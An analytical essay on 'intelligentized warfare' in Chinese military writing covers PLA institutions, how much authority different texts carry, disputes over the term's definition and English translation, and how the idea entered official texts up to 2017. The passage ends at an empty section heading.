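# "Intelligentized warfare" in Chinese military writing

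## The Chinese military and its published writing on war

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the Chinese military's name for the kind of war it expects next, in which artificial intelligence takes the central place that computer networks hold today. Chinese officers and military scholars have written about it since the mid-2010s in newspapers, journals, textbooks and official documents. That writing is the main evidence of whether they expect a lead in AI to decide wars. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a RAND Corporation study by Burke, Gunness and colleagues, treats the PLA's written concepts as the best available indication of how it would fight.

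The texts differ enormously in authority, though. A line from the party leader's report to a congress is policy, but in English translation it can look much the same as a line from a colonel's newspaper essay, which is not policy.

### The PLA and its institutions

The PLA is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party and owes its loyalty to the party, not the Chinese state. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is why political reliability counts for so much in senior appointments. Political commissars work alongside commanders, usually at the same rank, to keep units in line with party directives. The PLA has four services (army, navy, air force and rocket force), four support forces (for aerospace, cyberspace, information and logistics) and five regional theater commands.

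The Central Military Commission oversees all of this. It is the party body through which its chairman, Xi Jinping, commands the PLA. Fifteen departments, offices and commissions report to it, along with a joint operations center. Xi has purged so many of the commission's members that by October 2026 only he and one general, Zhang Shengmin, remained, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). In February 2026, Lin and colleagues counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and 65 more who were missing or possibly purged. The purges affect how to read Chinese military texts, because an article's weight depends partly on its author's post, and many holders of senior posts have lost them.

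The Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University produce most of the serious theory. The Academy is the PLA's leading research institute. Burke and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which the party leadership supplies a general theory of war, the commission turns it into strategy, and the commission and the Academy together work out doctrine and operational concepts. The National Defense University trains commanders from senior colonel (the rank just below major general) upward, and its staff write the books those officers study.

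### Which texts carry authority

The most authoritative texts are leaders' reports and strategic guidelines, followed in order by defence white papers, the textbook *The Science of Military Strategy*, the journal *China Military Science*, signed articles in the newspaper *PLA Daily*, and books or essays by individual officers.

A party leader's report to a congress is party policy. In his 2017 report, Xi called on the PLA to complete its modernization by 2035 and to become a world-class military by 2050. Such reports set goals and approved phrases but seldom give the reasoning. The military strategic guidelines, in which the commission tells the PLA what kind of war to prepare for, have the most practical authority. The commission has not published them in recent years, as Joel Wuthnow of the American National Defense University notes in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest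 Strategy Textbook*, so foreign analysts reconstruct them from less authoritative documents. Wuthnow inferred from a textbook's postscript that the commission had revised the guidelines at some point after the party congress of October 2017.

Defence white papers are the nearest public substitute for the unpublished guidelines. The government's information office publishes them, and they have used the guidelines' language. The 2004 paper gave the PLA's objective as winning "local wars" (limited rather than all-out wars) "under the conditions of informatization". A white paper is good evidence of what the leadership is willing to tell the public and foreign governments, but much less can be inferred from what it leaves out, because the guideline may contain more.

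*The Science of Military Strategy* (战略学) is a textbook on planning and conducting war at the highest level, and two institutions publish books under that title. The Academy issued editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. The National Defense University issued its own in 1999 and 2015 and revised the latter in 2017 and 2020. Some accounts wrongly list the university's 2020 book as the Academy's fourth edition, probably because of the shared title and the Academy's well-known 2013 edition. Wuthnow, who worked from the Chinese book, reports in China Brief that a team under the university's deputy commandant, Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, coordinated the drafting. *In Their Own Words*, from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research institute on the PLA, also names the university. The institute produced its English translation of the book with an automated translation engine,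 so any argument that depends on a particular English word needs to be checked against the Chinese.

Foreign analysts disagree about how much the textbook proves. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* says the drafting process produces something close to an authoritative consensus within the PLA. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads the 2020 book as doctrine, a "roadmap" for bringing AI into the force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Military Strategy* instead describes the Academy's version as an assessment that military scholars prepared for their colleagues and for political leaders, and points out that the Academy does not announce policy or the leadership's intentions. Wuthnow takes a middle position, calling the books doctrinal teaching materials rather than doctrine itself, but he thinks their authors had probably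 seen the guidelines and other classified papers.

Wuthnow's position fits the evidence best. The PLA's senior teachers can agree on a view of future war and teach it to every rising commander without an order from the commission. A passage in the textbook is therefore strong evidence of what the PLA teaches its senior officers but only indirect evidence of what its leaders have decided, a distinction Mayer does not make.

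Both versions are written mainly for Chinese officers, but the Academy translated its 2001 edition into English itself and made it available abroad. In a review also titled *The Science of Military Strategy*, Erickson advises readers to consider what message the publishers meant foreigners to take from the book. He does not dismiss it as propaganda because, he notes, its two editors, both major generals, advised the commission and the top party leadership.

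Articles in *China Military Science* (中国军事科学) draw their authority from their writers rather than from an institution. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on two of the journal's articles about AI and command, describes it as China's leading defence periodical. A major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University wrote one of the articles, and scholars from two military universities wrote the other. Their positions show that the ideas have respectable backing. But both articles consist largely of recommendations, which suggests that the PLA has not yet fully adopted what they propose.

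PLA Daily (解放军报) is the commission's official newspaper, but only some of what it prints is the commission's opinion, though people quote all of it that way. When the paper stated in early 2026 that the purged generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli had "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority, it was publishing the leadership's verdict. Signed articles on the theory pages do not commit the commission to a position, and they can disagree with one another. For example, *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (张 and 孟, 2026), a signed article in the "Military Forum" column, argues that AI will change how commanders think, with machines handling quantities and people making the qualitative judgements. The editors must have found this argument acceptable, and it may well reflect a common view.

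Books and essays by individual officers carry the least authority. The best known is *Unrestricted Warfare* (1999), in which two air force colonels, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, discussed how a weaker country might fight a stronger one by financial, legal and other non-military means. A military press published the book, but it was the colonels' own work rather than a statement of official policy. An American publisher later sold a translation with a subtitle calling it China's master plan to destroy America. Such works help show which ideas were in circulation, and often state them more boldly than texts written by committee.

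The PLA has recently tightened its control over research on military theory in general. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military theory work* (2026) announced rules, in force since 1 March 2026, on how the PLA plans, manages, registers and shares this research. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, considers the change fundamental and says it combines control from above with a division of labour between institutions. Articles published since the rules took effect may follow approved research plans more closely than earlier ones did, but that would not make them statements of policy.

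### Forms of war and the three stages

Nearly all of these texts rely on the concept of a "form of war" (战争形态), a historical type of war that PLA theorists identify mainly by its leading weapons technology. The idea has Marxist roots. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an article on military AI in PLA Daily (解放军报), opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that once armies put a technical advance to use, it changes their way of fighting almost by force, and often against their commanders' will. On this view, generals cannot choose the form of war and can only recognize it early or late. PLA writers therefore always have a reason to worry about the next technology. This view does not by itself imply that the side with the better technology wins.

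Chinese theorists divide modern military development into three stages. Mechanization (机械化) introduces engine-driven machines such as tanks, aircraft and warships. Informatization (信息化) links sensors, command posts and precision weapons through networks, so that an army can find a target and hit it from far away. Intelligentization (智能化) adds AI and autonomous machines.

The shock of the 1991 Gulf War prompted the second stage. A US-led coalition defeated Iraq's large mechanized army in about six weeks, and the PLA was also a large ground force that was not very modern. According to Burke and colleagues, the party leader Jiang Zemin and his strategists concluded that networked precision strikes amounted to a revolution in military affairs, and that China was badly prepared to face such strikes in a conflict with the United States over Taiwan.

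New guidelines in 1993 required the PLA to prepare for local wars under "modern, high-tech conditions". Chinese planners summarized the task as "three attacks, three defenses", meaning attacks on the enemy's stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and helicopters, and defense against precision strikes, electronic warfare and reconnaissance. Money went to the missile force, the air force and the navy while the ground forces shrank. The guidelines of 2004 changed the wording to local wars "under informatized conditions", and those of 2015 changed it to "informatized local wars". Burke and colleagues see a real shift in the last change. In 2004 information technology was a condition under which the PLA would have to fight, and by 2015 it had become the main means of fighting and winning.

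PLA theorists in those years ranked information superiority above air and sea superiority, though they accepted that a force would usually hold it only for limited periods. The Academy's 2013 textbook describes computer networks as "a decisive factor and basic condition" in the change to informatized war. "Decisive" here refers to what turns one form of war into another, not to what determines who wins.

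The stages overlap, and the PLA does not claim to have finished the second. In March 2026 the military commentator Zhang Junshe told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization and made important progress on informatization, but had only just started on intelligentization. *国防支出首提“智能化”* (郭, 2026) also records his formula for combining the three, with mechanization as the foundation, informatization in the leading role and intelligentization as the direction.

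Official vocabulary has changed more slowly than the theory pages. In November 2026 the PLA was distributing a new edition of its glossary of military terms, the first since 2011. 康 and 贾 (2026) reported in *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* that the compilers had replaced or revised more than 80 per cent of the content. New entries include "saturation attack by unmanned swarms". Yet an Academy expert who helped compile the glossary said it met the basic needs of joint operations under future "informatized" conditions. Five days earlier, 张 and 孟 had treated intelligentized war as an established subject in a PLA Daily article.

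### The OODA loop

Chinese writers on AI in war also often assume that readers have some familiarity with an American idea, the OODA loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one sees), deciding and acting, which each side tries to complete faster than the other. Two drivers looking for a space in a full car park go through the same cycle. Each sees a car's reversing lights come on, works out that a space is about to open, decides to take it and turns the wheel. The slower driver finds the space taken and has to start looking again.

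## What intelligentized warfare means and how the term is translated

PLA writers use the term "intelligentized warfare" far more often than they define it. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) tried to work out its meaning by reading a large number of Chinese articles. They wrote their study, *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, for CNA, an American research organisation that works on military questions for the US government.

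### What 52 articles had in common

Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for the terms "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" and collected 52 articles published between 18 October 2017 and 1 December 2020. They chose the starting date because Xi told the party congress that day that the PLA would speed up military intelligentization. They coded the articles by theme. PLA Daily supplied 69 per cent of the articles, and the rest came from Study Times (9 per cent), China Social Science News (8), China National Defense News (6), Science & Technology Daily (4) and China Youth Daily (4). Writers from the Academy of Military Science wrote over a quarter of the articles.

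The sample is good evidence of what PLA Daily's theory pages printed in the three years after Xi's speech, but weaker evidence of what the PLA as a whole believed. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that newspaper articles of this kind often pass quickly over technical problems. The search terms would also miss articles by an officer who thought the idea overblown and avoided the vocabulary. The collection stops two years before ChatGPT came out, and for these writers the obvious example of powerful AI was AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

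Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no agreed definition, and most of the articles offered none. They quote one of the few exceptions, by Xu Jinhua, Huang Heqing and Yuan Yi, who describe "the extensive use of AI in various fields of military construction" to improve a military system, with AI enhancing, extending and replacing human intelligence. This definition fits a modernization programme better than a kind of war. "Military construction" is the usual English translation of the Chinese term for building up and running the armed forces, and the paper's title shows that Xu and his co-authors set out to explain mechanization, informatization and intelligentization.

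*PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, by Masafumi Iida of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, gives two other definitions from Chinese sources, and these do describe a war. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University call intelligentized warfare a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods". Li Minghai, of the same university, describes integrated warfare that runs on the Internet of Things (everyday objects and machines connected to a network), in which forces use intelligentized weapons and matching methods on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains. His definition is partly circular, because it explains intelligentized warfare by intelligentized weapons.

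Although they disagreed about the definition, the writers in the CNA sample mostly shared three ideas about what sets this kind of war apart:

- AI and autonomous systems are so common and so important that they mark a new and more advanced stage of war.
- Human and machine intelligence work together, and AI takes over functions that people used to perform.
- AI spreads into every military activity, including command, weapons, training, logistics and intelligence.

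Of the three shared ideas, the idea that AI takes over human functions best distinguishes one kind of war from another. An army could satisfy much of the last idea by using AI in its payroll office and spare-parts depots, without changing how it fights. None of the three implies that the side with the better AI wins.

### Data, algorithms and computing power

Of the 52 articles, 31 discussed at least one of the three things that AI needs: data, algorithms and computing power. Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering, who equated algorithms with intelligence, computing power with speed, and data with resources.

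A navy might want a program that identifies warships in satellite pictures. The data would be thousands of earlier pictures in which someone has marked the ships. The algorithm would be the procedure for learning from those pictures what a destroyer looks like. Computing power would determine whether the program can identify a destroyer before it moves away.

Chinese writers call data the "new oil" and the most important resource in intelligentized war. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science therefore asked the PLA to centralize its databases, adopt common formats and open standards, and build databases specifically for military use. These requests suggest that the PLA's data were badly organized. In *Battlefield Singularity*, the American analyst Elsa Kania (2017) had already reported that China was on course to hold a fifth of the world's data by 2020, but she thought the PLA might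 struggle to collect and share data on its own forces and likely opponents, for which online shopping records are no substitute.

Some writers expect war to become a contest between algorithms, in which the side with the better ones predicts battlefield events sooner and more accurately. They suggest that this side might even win without fighting, the ideal of the ancient strategist Sun Tzu. When they discuss computing power, the writers stress real-time processing, and several look forward to quantum, optical and biological computers. One of them, Chai Shan, argued that complete data and advanced algorithms would not be enough without strong computing power. Chai also wrote that the better a side's data, computing power and algorithms, "the greater the probability of victory".

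Some of the interest in data suggested by the figure of 31 articles may reflect one institute's campaign. From September to November 2019, the Academy ran a weekly series on military data in PLA Daily, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite at least three of its instalments. The count also includes articles that discuss a subject only briefly, whether or not the writer thought it decisive.

### Neighbouring terms

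In informatized warfare (信息化战争), networks carry information to people, who work out what it means and decide what to do. In intelligentized warfare, machines do part of the interpreting and deciding. An informatized headquarters might show its commander forty ships on a screen, while an intelligentized one would also mark the six that are probably carrying troops and suggest which to sink first. Xu Chunlei and colleagues, whom Iida cites, regard the command systems of informatized war as "external tools of the human brain" and those of the future as an extension of it.

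PLA writers disagree about whether intelligentized warfare is a new kind of war or a late stage of the existing kind. Li Shijiang and his colleagues consider it new, and compare the change to the arrival of gunpowder or the steam engine. Li Minghai also considers it new, arguing that changes in the economy produce new kinds of war: handicrafts produced wars of spears and swords, factories produced mechanized war, the information industry produced informatized war, and an economy in which AI takes over calculation from the human brain will produce intelligentized war.

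Wang Li, a researcher at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, sees mainly continuity. He holds that military intelligentization inherits and develops informatization, and will change informatized war gradually. According to Kania, Major General Wang Kebin, who once ran the PLA's informatization department, had likewise placed intelligentization inside China's "information revolution", as the step after digitalization and networking. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College recall that "intelligentized warfare" was once just a subcategory of informatized warfare. They now call it both the "highest form of informatized warfare" and an advanced form that has "sublated" informatized warfare, a term from Hegel and Marx for absorbing something while going beyond it.

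Li Dapeng's position is the most sensible. He argues that AI is a kind of information technology, so intelligentized war must also be informatized war at a higher level. In his view, whether it becomes a revolution on the scale of mechanized or nuclear war depends on how far AI develops. Iida thinks most participants in the debate could accept something close to this. It also implies that the PLA, which still has trouble sharing information between its services, will still have to fix that problem even if it adopts AI.

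Military intelligentization (军事智能化) is broader than intelligentized warfare. Pollpeter and Kerrigan use it for all military applications of AI, while "intelligent warfare" tends to mean the use of AI in war itself. For example, a military hospital that uses AI to schedule surgery is part of military intelligentization but is not waging intelligentized warfare. They acknowledge that Chinese writers often use the terms together and sometimes interchangeably. Still, Xi's 2017 instruction was to speed up military intelligentization, which a person can support without believing that a new form of war has arrived.

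"Intelligentized operations" (智能化作战) refers to the fighting itself. Chinese distinguishes war (战争) from operations or combat (作战), whereas the English word "warfare" can cover both. An attack on an airfield by a swarm of autonomous drones would be an intelligentized operation even in a war whose other battles looked like those of 2003. "Intelligentized war" would therefore be a slightly better translation of 智能化战争 than the usual "intelligentized warfare", which can sound like a technique an army may choose to use.

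Unmanned warfare is also distinct from intelligentized warfare. *China's National Defense in the New Era*, the State Council Information Office's 2019 defence white paper, lists "intelligent" and "unmanned" as separate trends in weapons, alongside long-range precision and stealth. A general's staff may use highly intelligent software to plan an attack, and a drone flown by remote control need not contain any AI. Writers who cite drones as proof of intelligentized warfare therefore often show only that no pilot was aboard. The term "unmanned" is itself a little misleading, because people still command the machine. Kania considered "uninhabited" more accurate but kept "unmanned" to match the Chinese (无人).

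### A test for a new form of war

Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei and Yuan Yi (2019) give a usable test for whether a new form of war exists in *突出主要内容搞好战争设计*, an article on how to plan for future wars that appeared on PLA Daily's "Military Forum" page on 20 June. They divide a form of war into three parts: equipment and its technology, the organization of forces, and the way those forces fight. By their test, a new form exists once all three have changed in kind, one after another.

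The authors call the change in equipment fundamental and "decisive" (决定性), and treat the changes in organization and methods as its consequences. As in the Academy's 2013 textbook, "decisive" means that the change brings about a new form of war, not that it determines who wins.

By this test, Wang and his co-authors counted war with cold weapons such as swords, war with firearms, mechanized war and informatized war as the four forms of war up to 2019. They did not include intelligentized war. They wrote that recent conflicts mixed several generations of weapons but were on the whole moving toward an advanced stage of informatized war, with intelligentized features becoming clearer. Their colleague Yang Yaohui used the terms less carefully elsewhere on the same page, placing a new networked combat system first in the "intelligent age" and, a few paragraphs later, in the "information age".

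By the 2019 test, the war of autumn 2020 between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh was fairly clearly an advanced informatized war. Azerbaijan destroyed a large part of Armenia's armour and air defences with Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it. This was a real change in method, because a middling air force watched and struck a battlefield almost continuously without risking its pilots. But crews on the ground flew the TB2s by remote control, and the equipment was new mainly because it was cheap, unmanned and well networked, which are the qualities of informatized war. Azerbaijan also did not reorganize its army around the drones, and its infantry still had to take the town of Shusha on foot.

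Chinese and Western discussions of AI in war often cite the Karabakh war. The catalogue description of *Intelligent wars*, an English-language book about military development in the age of AI, lists it alongside the tracking of Osama bin Laden and the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. These cases all involve precise intelligence and strikes from a distance, but most do not depend on a machine replacing human judgement. The CNA sample provides little evidence of how PLA writers reacted to the Karabakh war because it ends three weeks after the ceasefire.

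American targeting in 2026 is a much better candidate than Karabakh for a change in kind, because AI takes over a mental task. The US armed forces use an AI-enabled system called Maven to support their targeting. Software of this kind sifts images and other reports and proposes targets, work that large teams of analysts used to do.

Whether it counts as a change in equipment depends on what "equipment" includes. Wang and his co-authors identify a form of war chiefly by the technology of its main weapons, and the aircraft and missiles that strike the targets are of familiar types. If "equipment" also includes command systems, as it reasonably should, the first condition is at least partly met. The other conditions are not met, because the US armed forces still consist of the same kinds of squadrons, ships and brigades, and striking many targets quickly from the air is an old American method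 that AI has made faster. So the 2019 verdict still seems right for 2026, although the intelligentized features are now much more obvious.

The test has two weaknesses. It sets no threshold for a "change in kind", so an enthusiast and a sceptic could reasonably disagree about the same war. It was also designed around weapons, whereas AI may have its largest effect on headquarters. But the test requires more than one impressive machine as evidence of a new form of war, which makes it more demanding than much of the writing about intelligentized war.

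### "Intelligentized", "intelligent" and "smart"

The Chinese word 智能化 consists of 智能, "intelligence" in the sense of mental ability, and 化, which works like the English endings "-ize" and "-ization". English writers have translated it as "intelligentized" (or "intelligentised" in British spelling), "intelligent" and "smart".

Kania preferred "intelligentization" to "smart" for two reasons: *China Military Science*, the Academy's journal, had itself used the word in English, and the word shows the parallel with "informatization" (信息化). The second reason is stronger, because the Chinese words for mechanization, informatization and intelligentization all end in 化, so a reader sees at once that they form a series. Kania also noted that PLA writers use the same word as an adjective for any system with AI in it, from an autonomous aircraft to a "smart" device. An "intelligentized" logistics system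 in a Chinese article may therefore be a modest piece of software unconnected to any theory of future war.

"Intelligent warfare" is more natural English and has good authority. The government's translators used it in the 2019 white paper, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan chose it for their study. Colonel Liu (2023), a serving PLA officer, also used it in *The New Evolution of Warfare*, which he wrote in English for foreign readers. The claim is the same, but the term's place in the series is harder to see. "Intelligent" can also sound like praise, and "intelligence" in a military text usually means information about the enemy. The white paper's English is especially awkward where it promises to "speed up the development of intelligent military". The Chinese phrase refers to the process of bringing AI into military affairs.

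Translating 智能化 as "smart" can mislead readers. People have called laser-guided and satellite-guided weapons "smart bombs" for decades, and the PLA's scheme places those weapons in informatized war, the stage before intelligentized war. A reader who sees "smart weapons" in a Chinese document may therefore place them in the earlier stage. The government's translators described a trend in weapons as "smart" in the 2015 white paper and "intelligent" in 2019. The Chinese word was 智能化 both times, so the change in English does not reflect a change in Chinese thinking. China Policy's *military AI key to future wars*, a summary of a Chinese expert's views, says AI is set to dominate the drive to make the military "smart". The meaning is clear there because the same sentence mentions AI.

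Japanese writers have an easier choice because they can print the Chinese characters almost unchanged, as 智能化戦争. "Intelligence" is normally written 知能 in Japanese, so keeping 智能 marks the term as Chinese. It also leaves the term's meaning open.

The Chinese characters printed beside a translation can also be wrong. The English version of Iida's paper, which his institute published in January 2022, opens with the statement that since the early 2010s China had expected future wars to be "informatized warfare", but the characters beside that phrase are 智能化战争, intelligentized warfare. This is plainly a misprint, because the sentence introduces the Academy's 2013 textbook, which was about informatized war, and a page later the same English phrase appears with the correct characters, 信息化战争. The error doesn't affect Iida's argument, but anyone who trusted the characters over the English would conclude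 that the PLA was already debating intelligentized war in about 2011, years before the term came into general use.

### "Winning mechanism"

Many Chinese articles on AI set out to explain the "winning mechanism" (制胜机理) of intelligentized war. Chinese scientists use the last two characters, 机理, for the mechanism of a chemical reaction or a drug. Wang, Bai and Yuan define a winning mechanism as the necessary process by which the various factors in war bring about victory. They build it from the laws of war, which cover war's nature, causes and development, and the laws of guiding war, which cover what a commander should do about it. Planners are then supposed to derive operational concepts from the mechanism, and the forces they need from the concepts.

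"Winning mechanism" is an accurate translation, but English readers may take it to mean a device that wins wars or a cause that somebody has tested. In PLA theory every form of war has its own winning mechanism, so the term in an article's title does not necessarily imply that AI guarantees victory. The definition also combines explanation with advice. In the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Stratagems for Establishing Wartime Electromagnetic Dominance*, the winning mechanism in a PLA text on electronic warfare is "the inherent basis and path" to dominance, with four steps: gather advantages, integrate at several levels, release energy precisely and produce effects in many areas. These steps are closer to instructions than to a scientific finding. English translations tend to lose the important word "necessary" (必然), which gives the Chinese definition a more confident and more Marxist tone than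 "mechanism" suggests.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan translate the title of an influential article by Li Minghai, 智能化战争的制胜机理变在哪里, as "Where is the Winning Mechanism of Intelligent Warfare?" This omits the verb 变, "to change", which Iida keeps in "Where the Winning Mechanism of Intelligentized Warfare Has Changed". Without the verb, Li seems to be looking for a mechanism that nobody has found yet. In the Chinese title, he assumes there was an older mechanism and asks what is different about the new one.

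A looser translation can mislead further. *Train For A Fight* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, says Chinese strategists expect future conflicts to depend partly on the "intelligent dominance of victory mechanisms". This suggests that one side will seize control of the mechanisms. The Chinese phrase more probably means that AI will play the leading part in how wars are won, which would describe the character of future war without predicting which country prevails.

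The term "winning mechanisms" is likely to become more common. Tang reports that the PLA's new regulations on military theory require research into winning mechanisms, including those of informatized war. Authors therefore have a reason to use the phrase even if they haven't identified such a mechanism. CSIS's *Translation Matters*, an American guide to translation problems, warns that people in policy debates may use official terminology as a ritual, to give political cover to a new or controversial idea.

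### "On the horizon"

The best-known official sentence on the subject comes from the 2019 white paper. In the government's English version, war is evolving towards informationized warfare, "and intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese for the last part is 智能化战争初现端倪. 初现 means "first appear" and 端倪 means a clue or first visible trace, so a closer translation would be "the first signs of intelligentized war have appeared".

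Both versions imply that this kind of war has not fully arrived. The English phrase "on the horizon" suggests something still distant that has had no effect yet, while the Chinese refers to evidence that people can already observe. The Chinese wording is also close to what Wang, Bai and Yuan had written a month earlier, that intelligentized features were becoming clearer in an age of informatized war. The translation therefore changes the claim modestly, from an observation to something more like a forecast. Neither version includes a claim about whether AI decides wars.

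The official translators also left out the word "accelerating" (加速), so in the State Council Information Office's English the form of war is merely "evolving" toward informatized war. This makes the English calmer than the Chinese in two places in the same sentence. The change could be meant to reassure foreign readers, but a preference for smoother prose is an equally good explanation, and the rest of the paragraph is not reassuring. It describes military competition as already "undergoing historic changes", and the next paragraph warns of technological surprise and a widening technology gap.

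American-based publications partly corrected this. The Diplomat's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019) and the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* restore "accelerating", which conveys the speed of change more faithfully, and replace "intelligent" with "intelligentized". Both keep "on the horizon", which leaves the timing vague.

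Masaaki Yatsuzuka, a colleague of Iida's, discussed the white paper within weeks of its publication, and his Japanese translation is closer to the Chinese. *中国の国防白書 2019 と智能化戦争* (八塚 [Yatsuzuka], 2019) renders the phrase as 端緒が見られる, "first signs are seen", and keeps the reference to acceleration. Yatsuzuka takes the sentence as a new official judgement about the form of war and adds that military intelligentization is already partly real.

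His institute, NIDS, published an English version in October 2019 that uses the Chinese government's "on the horizon" throughout, and the phrase distorts his point about drones. Yatsuzuka mentions a small Chinese drone that flew over the territorial waters of the Senkaku Islands in May 2017 and a larger one that flew near the islands, which Japan controls and China claims, in April 2018. In Japanese, he suggests that such flights may be the first signs of intelligentization that the PLA talks about. In English, they "may be the intelligent warfare on the horizon", which makes little sense because the flights had already taken place. The translation also turns early signs of a process into a kind of war. In both versions, Yatsuzuka then treats AI control as a further step that would complicate such encounters more than remote control does.

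The same English version contains another error with larger consequences. Yatsuzuka quotes Li Minghai's definition, which lists the cognitive domain (認知領域) as the last area of fighting, but the English calls it the "intellectual" domain. The cognitive domain means the perceptions, judgement and will of the people on each side. The translator also used "intellectual domain" for the area in which the PLA hopes to gain superiority in intelligence (智能領域), so two different ideas share one name. A reader of the English alone could think Li is describing a contest of cleverness between machines. In Chinese and Japanese, his definition also includes attacks on people's beliefs and their willingness to keep fighting.

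## How the idea entered official Chinese texts, 2015 to 2026

The party adopted the vocabulary of intelligentized war gradually and kept using the older vocabulary of informatized war. The defence white paper of May 2015 used the word 智能化 ("intelligentized") only for a trend in weapons and did not mention intelligentized war. It said the form of war was "accelerating its evolution to informationization", in the translation from NIDS, and told the PLA to prepare for informatized local wars. By late 2026 Xi had called for an "intelligentized military system", and PLA Daily was printing essays on how to manage strategy in an age of intelligentized war.

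### The first articles and the Third Offset

Individual officers wrote about intelligentized warfare well before the white paper. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the National Defense University's strategic research institute, published a book on it in the early 2000s, according to Kania. In 2015, *China Military Science* published Major General Wang Kebin's account of intelligentization. On 28 January 2016, PLA Daily printed Pang's article 智能化军事革命曙光初现 (roughly, "First light of the intelligentized military revolution").

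Kania cites Pang's article as an example of how closely PLA researchers were following the Third Offset, an American programme. In American defence planning, an "offset" is an attempt to use better technology to make up for an opponent's strength, often its greater numbers. The first relied on nuclear weapons, and the second on precision weapons, stealth and the networks supporting them. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, was presenting the third to allies by January 2015. It centred on AI, robotics, autonomous guidance, advanced computing and big data, and Work wanted people and machines to fight as teams.

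Chinese officers had reason to take this seriously, because the second offset had produced much of the force that defeated Iraq in 1991. Kania found that they feared another "generational gap" between the PLA and the US armed forces. They also saw an opportunity, because China had come late to information technology but was starting not far behind the United States in AI, and a new kind of war might cancel some of the American lead in the old kind. Chinese writers use a driving metaphor for this, "overtaking on the bend" (弯道超车).

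Chinese military writers continued to argue from foreign plans. Yatsuzuka notes that a PLA Daily commentary of December 2017 cited an American robotics roadmap of 2013 and a Russian military robotics programme of 2014 as cause for alarm. Much of the early Chinese case that intelligentized war was coming therefore rested on what other governments said they intended to build. This was weaker evidence than the Gulf War, in which a force that already existed had won.

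### AlphaGo and the seminars of 2016

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Kania reports in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017) that the match led to several high-level workshops in the PLA. The editors of *China Military Science* summarized one on 2 April, under a title that linked the match to "the Intelligentization of Military Command and Decision-Making". Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College had already written an article, dated 18 March, that looked ahead to a "singularity" on the battlefield.

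Chinese military writers saw AlphaGo's success as a lesson about command more than about robots. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to examine them all, so a program that beats a champion must be doing something like judging a situation and planning ahead. Kania quotes a commentary in which "the board may be likened to the battlefield" and the player to a commander. On this view, AlphaGo had shown that a machine could equal people at the kind of analysis that war requires, and might contribute something people could not. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Go players can see every stone on the board, while a commander may not know where many of the enemy's ships are.

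In August 2016 the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department wrote in Qiushi (求是), the party's theoretical journal, that AI had "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support. This statement carried more weight than a seminar paper because the department runs joint operations for the commission.

AlphaGo gave an existing line of research a vivid example and a much larger audience, but it probably did not start that research. In December 2015, People's Daily had already profiled Liu Zhong, an engineer at the National University of Defense Technology who was building what the paper called an "external brain" for commanders. PLA researchers had also studied Deep Green, an American project of the 2000s to generate a commander's options and predict how each would turn out. And the Joint Staff Department presented its article as a study of the remarks Xi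 made when he visited the joint operations command centre.

### The AI plan and the party congress of 2017

In March 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, said the world was "entering the era of intelligentization". He expected AI to change how forces organize, equip themselves and fight, and said "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Liu was speaking as a delegate to the national legislature, so his remarks did not commit the PLA to anything, but they show what a senior science official believed and could say in public.

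The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion). It described AI as "a strategic technology that will lead the future". Its main military passage calls for AI to support command decisions, defence equipment and 军事推演, which Kania translates literally as "military deduction" and takes to cover planning, war-gaming and simulation. An army could adopt all of these uses without believing that a new form of war was coming.

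The idea first appeared in a text of the highest authority in October 2017, when Xi's report to the party congress called for China to "speed up the development of military intelligentization" (加快军事智能化发展). In the same passage, Xi used the language of informatized war, calling for better joint operations based on networked information systems. He also set a deadline of 2020 for basically completing mechanization and making major progress on informatization, but set none for intelligentization.

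Yatsuzuka observes that the Chinese debate suddenly became active after Xi's speech in October 2017. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's collection can't confirm this, because it begins on the day of the speech. But the change would make sense, because an officer who wrote about intelligentized war was now explaining a party instruction instead of offering a personal forecast.

### The white paper, the textbook and the plenum

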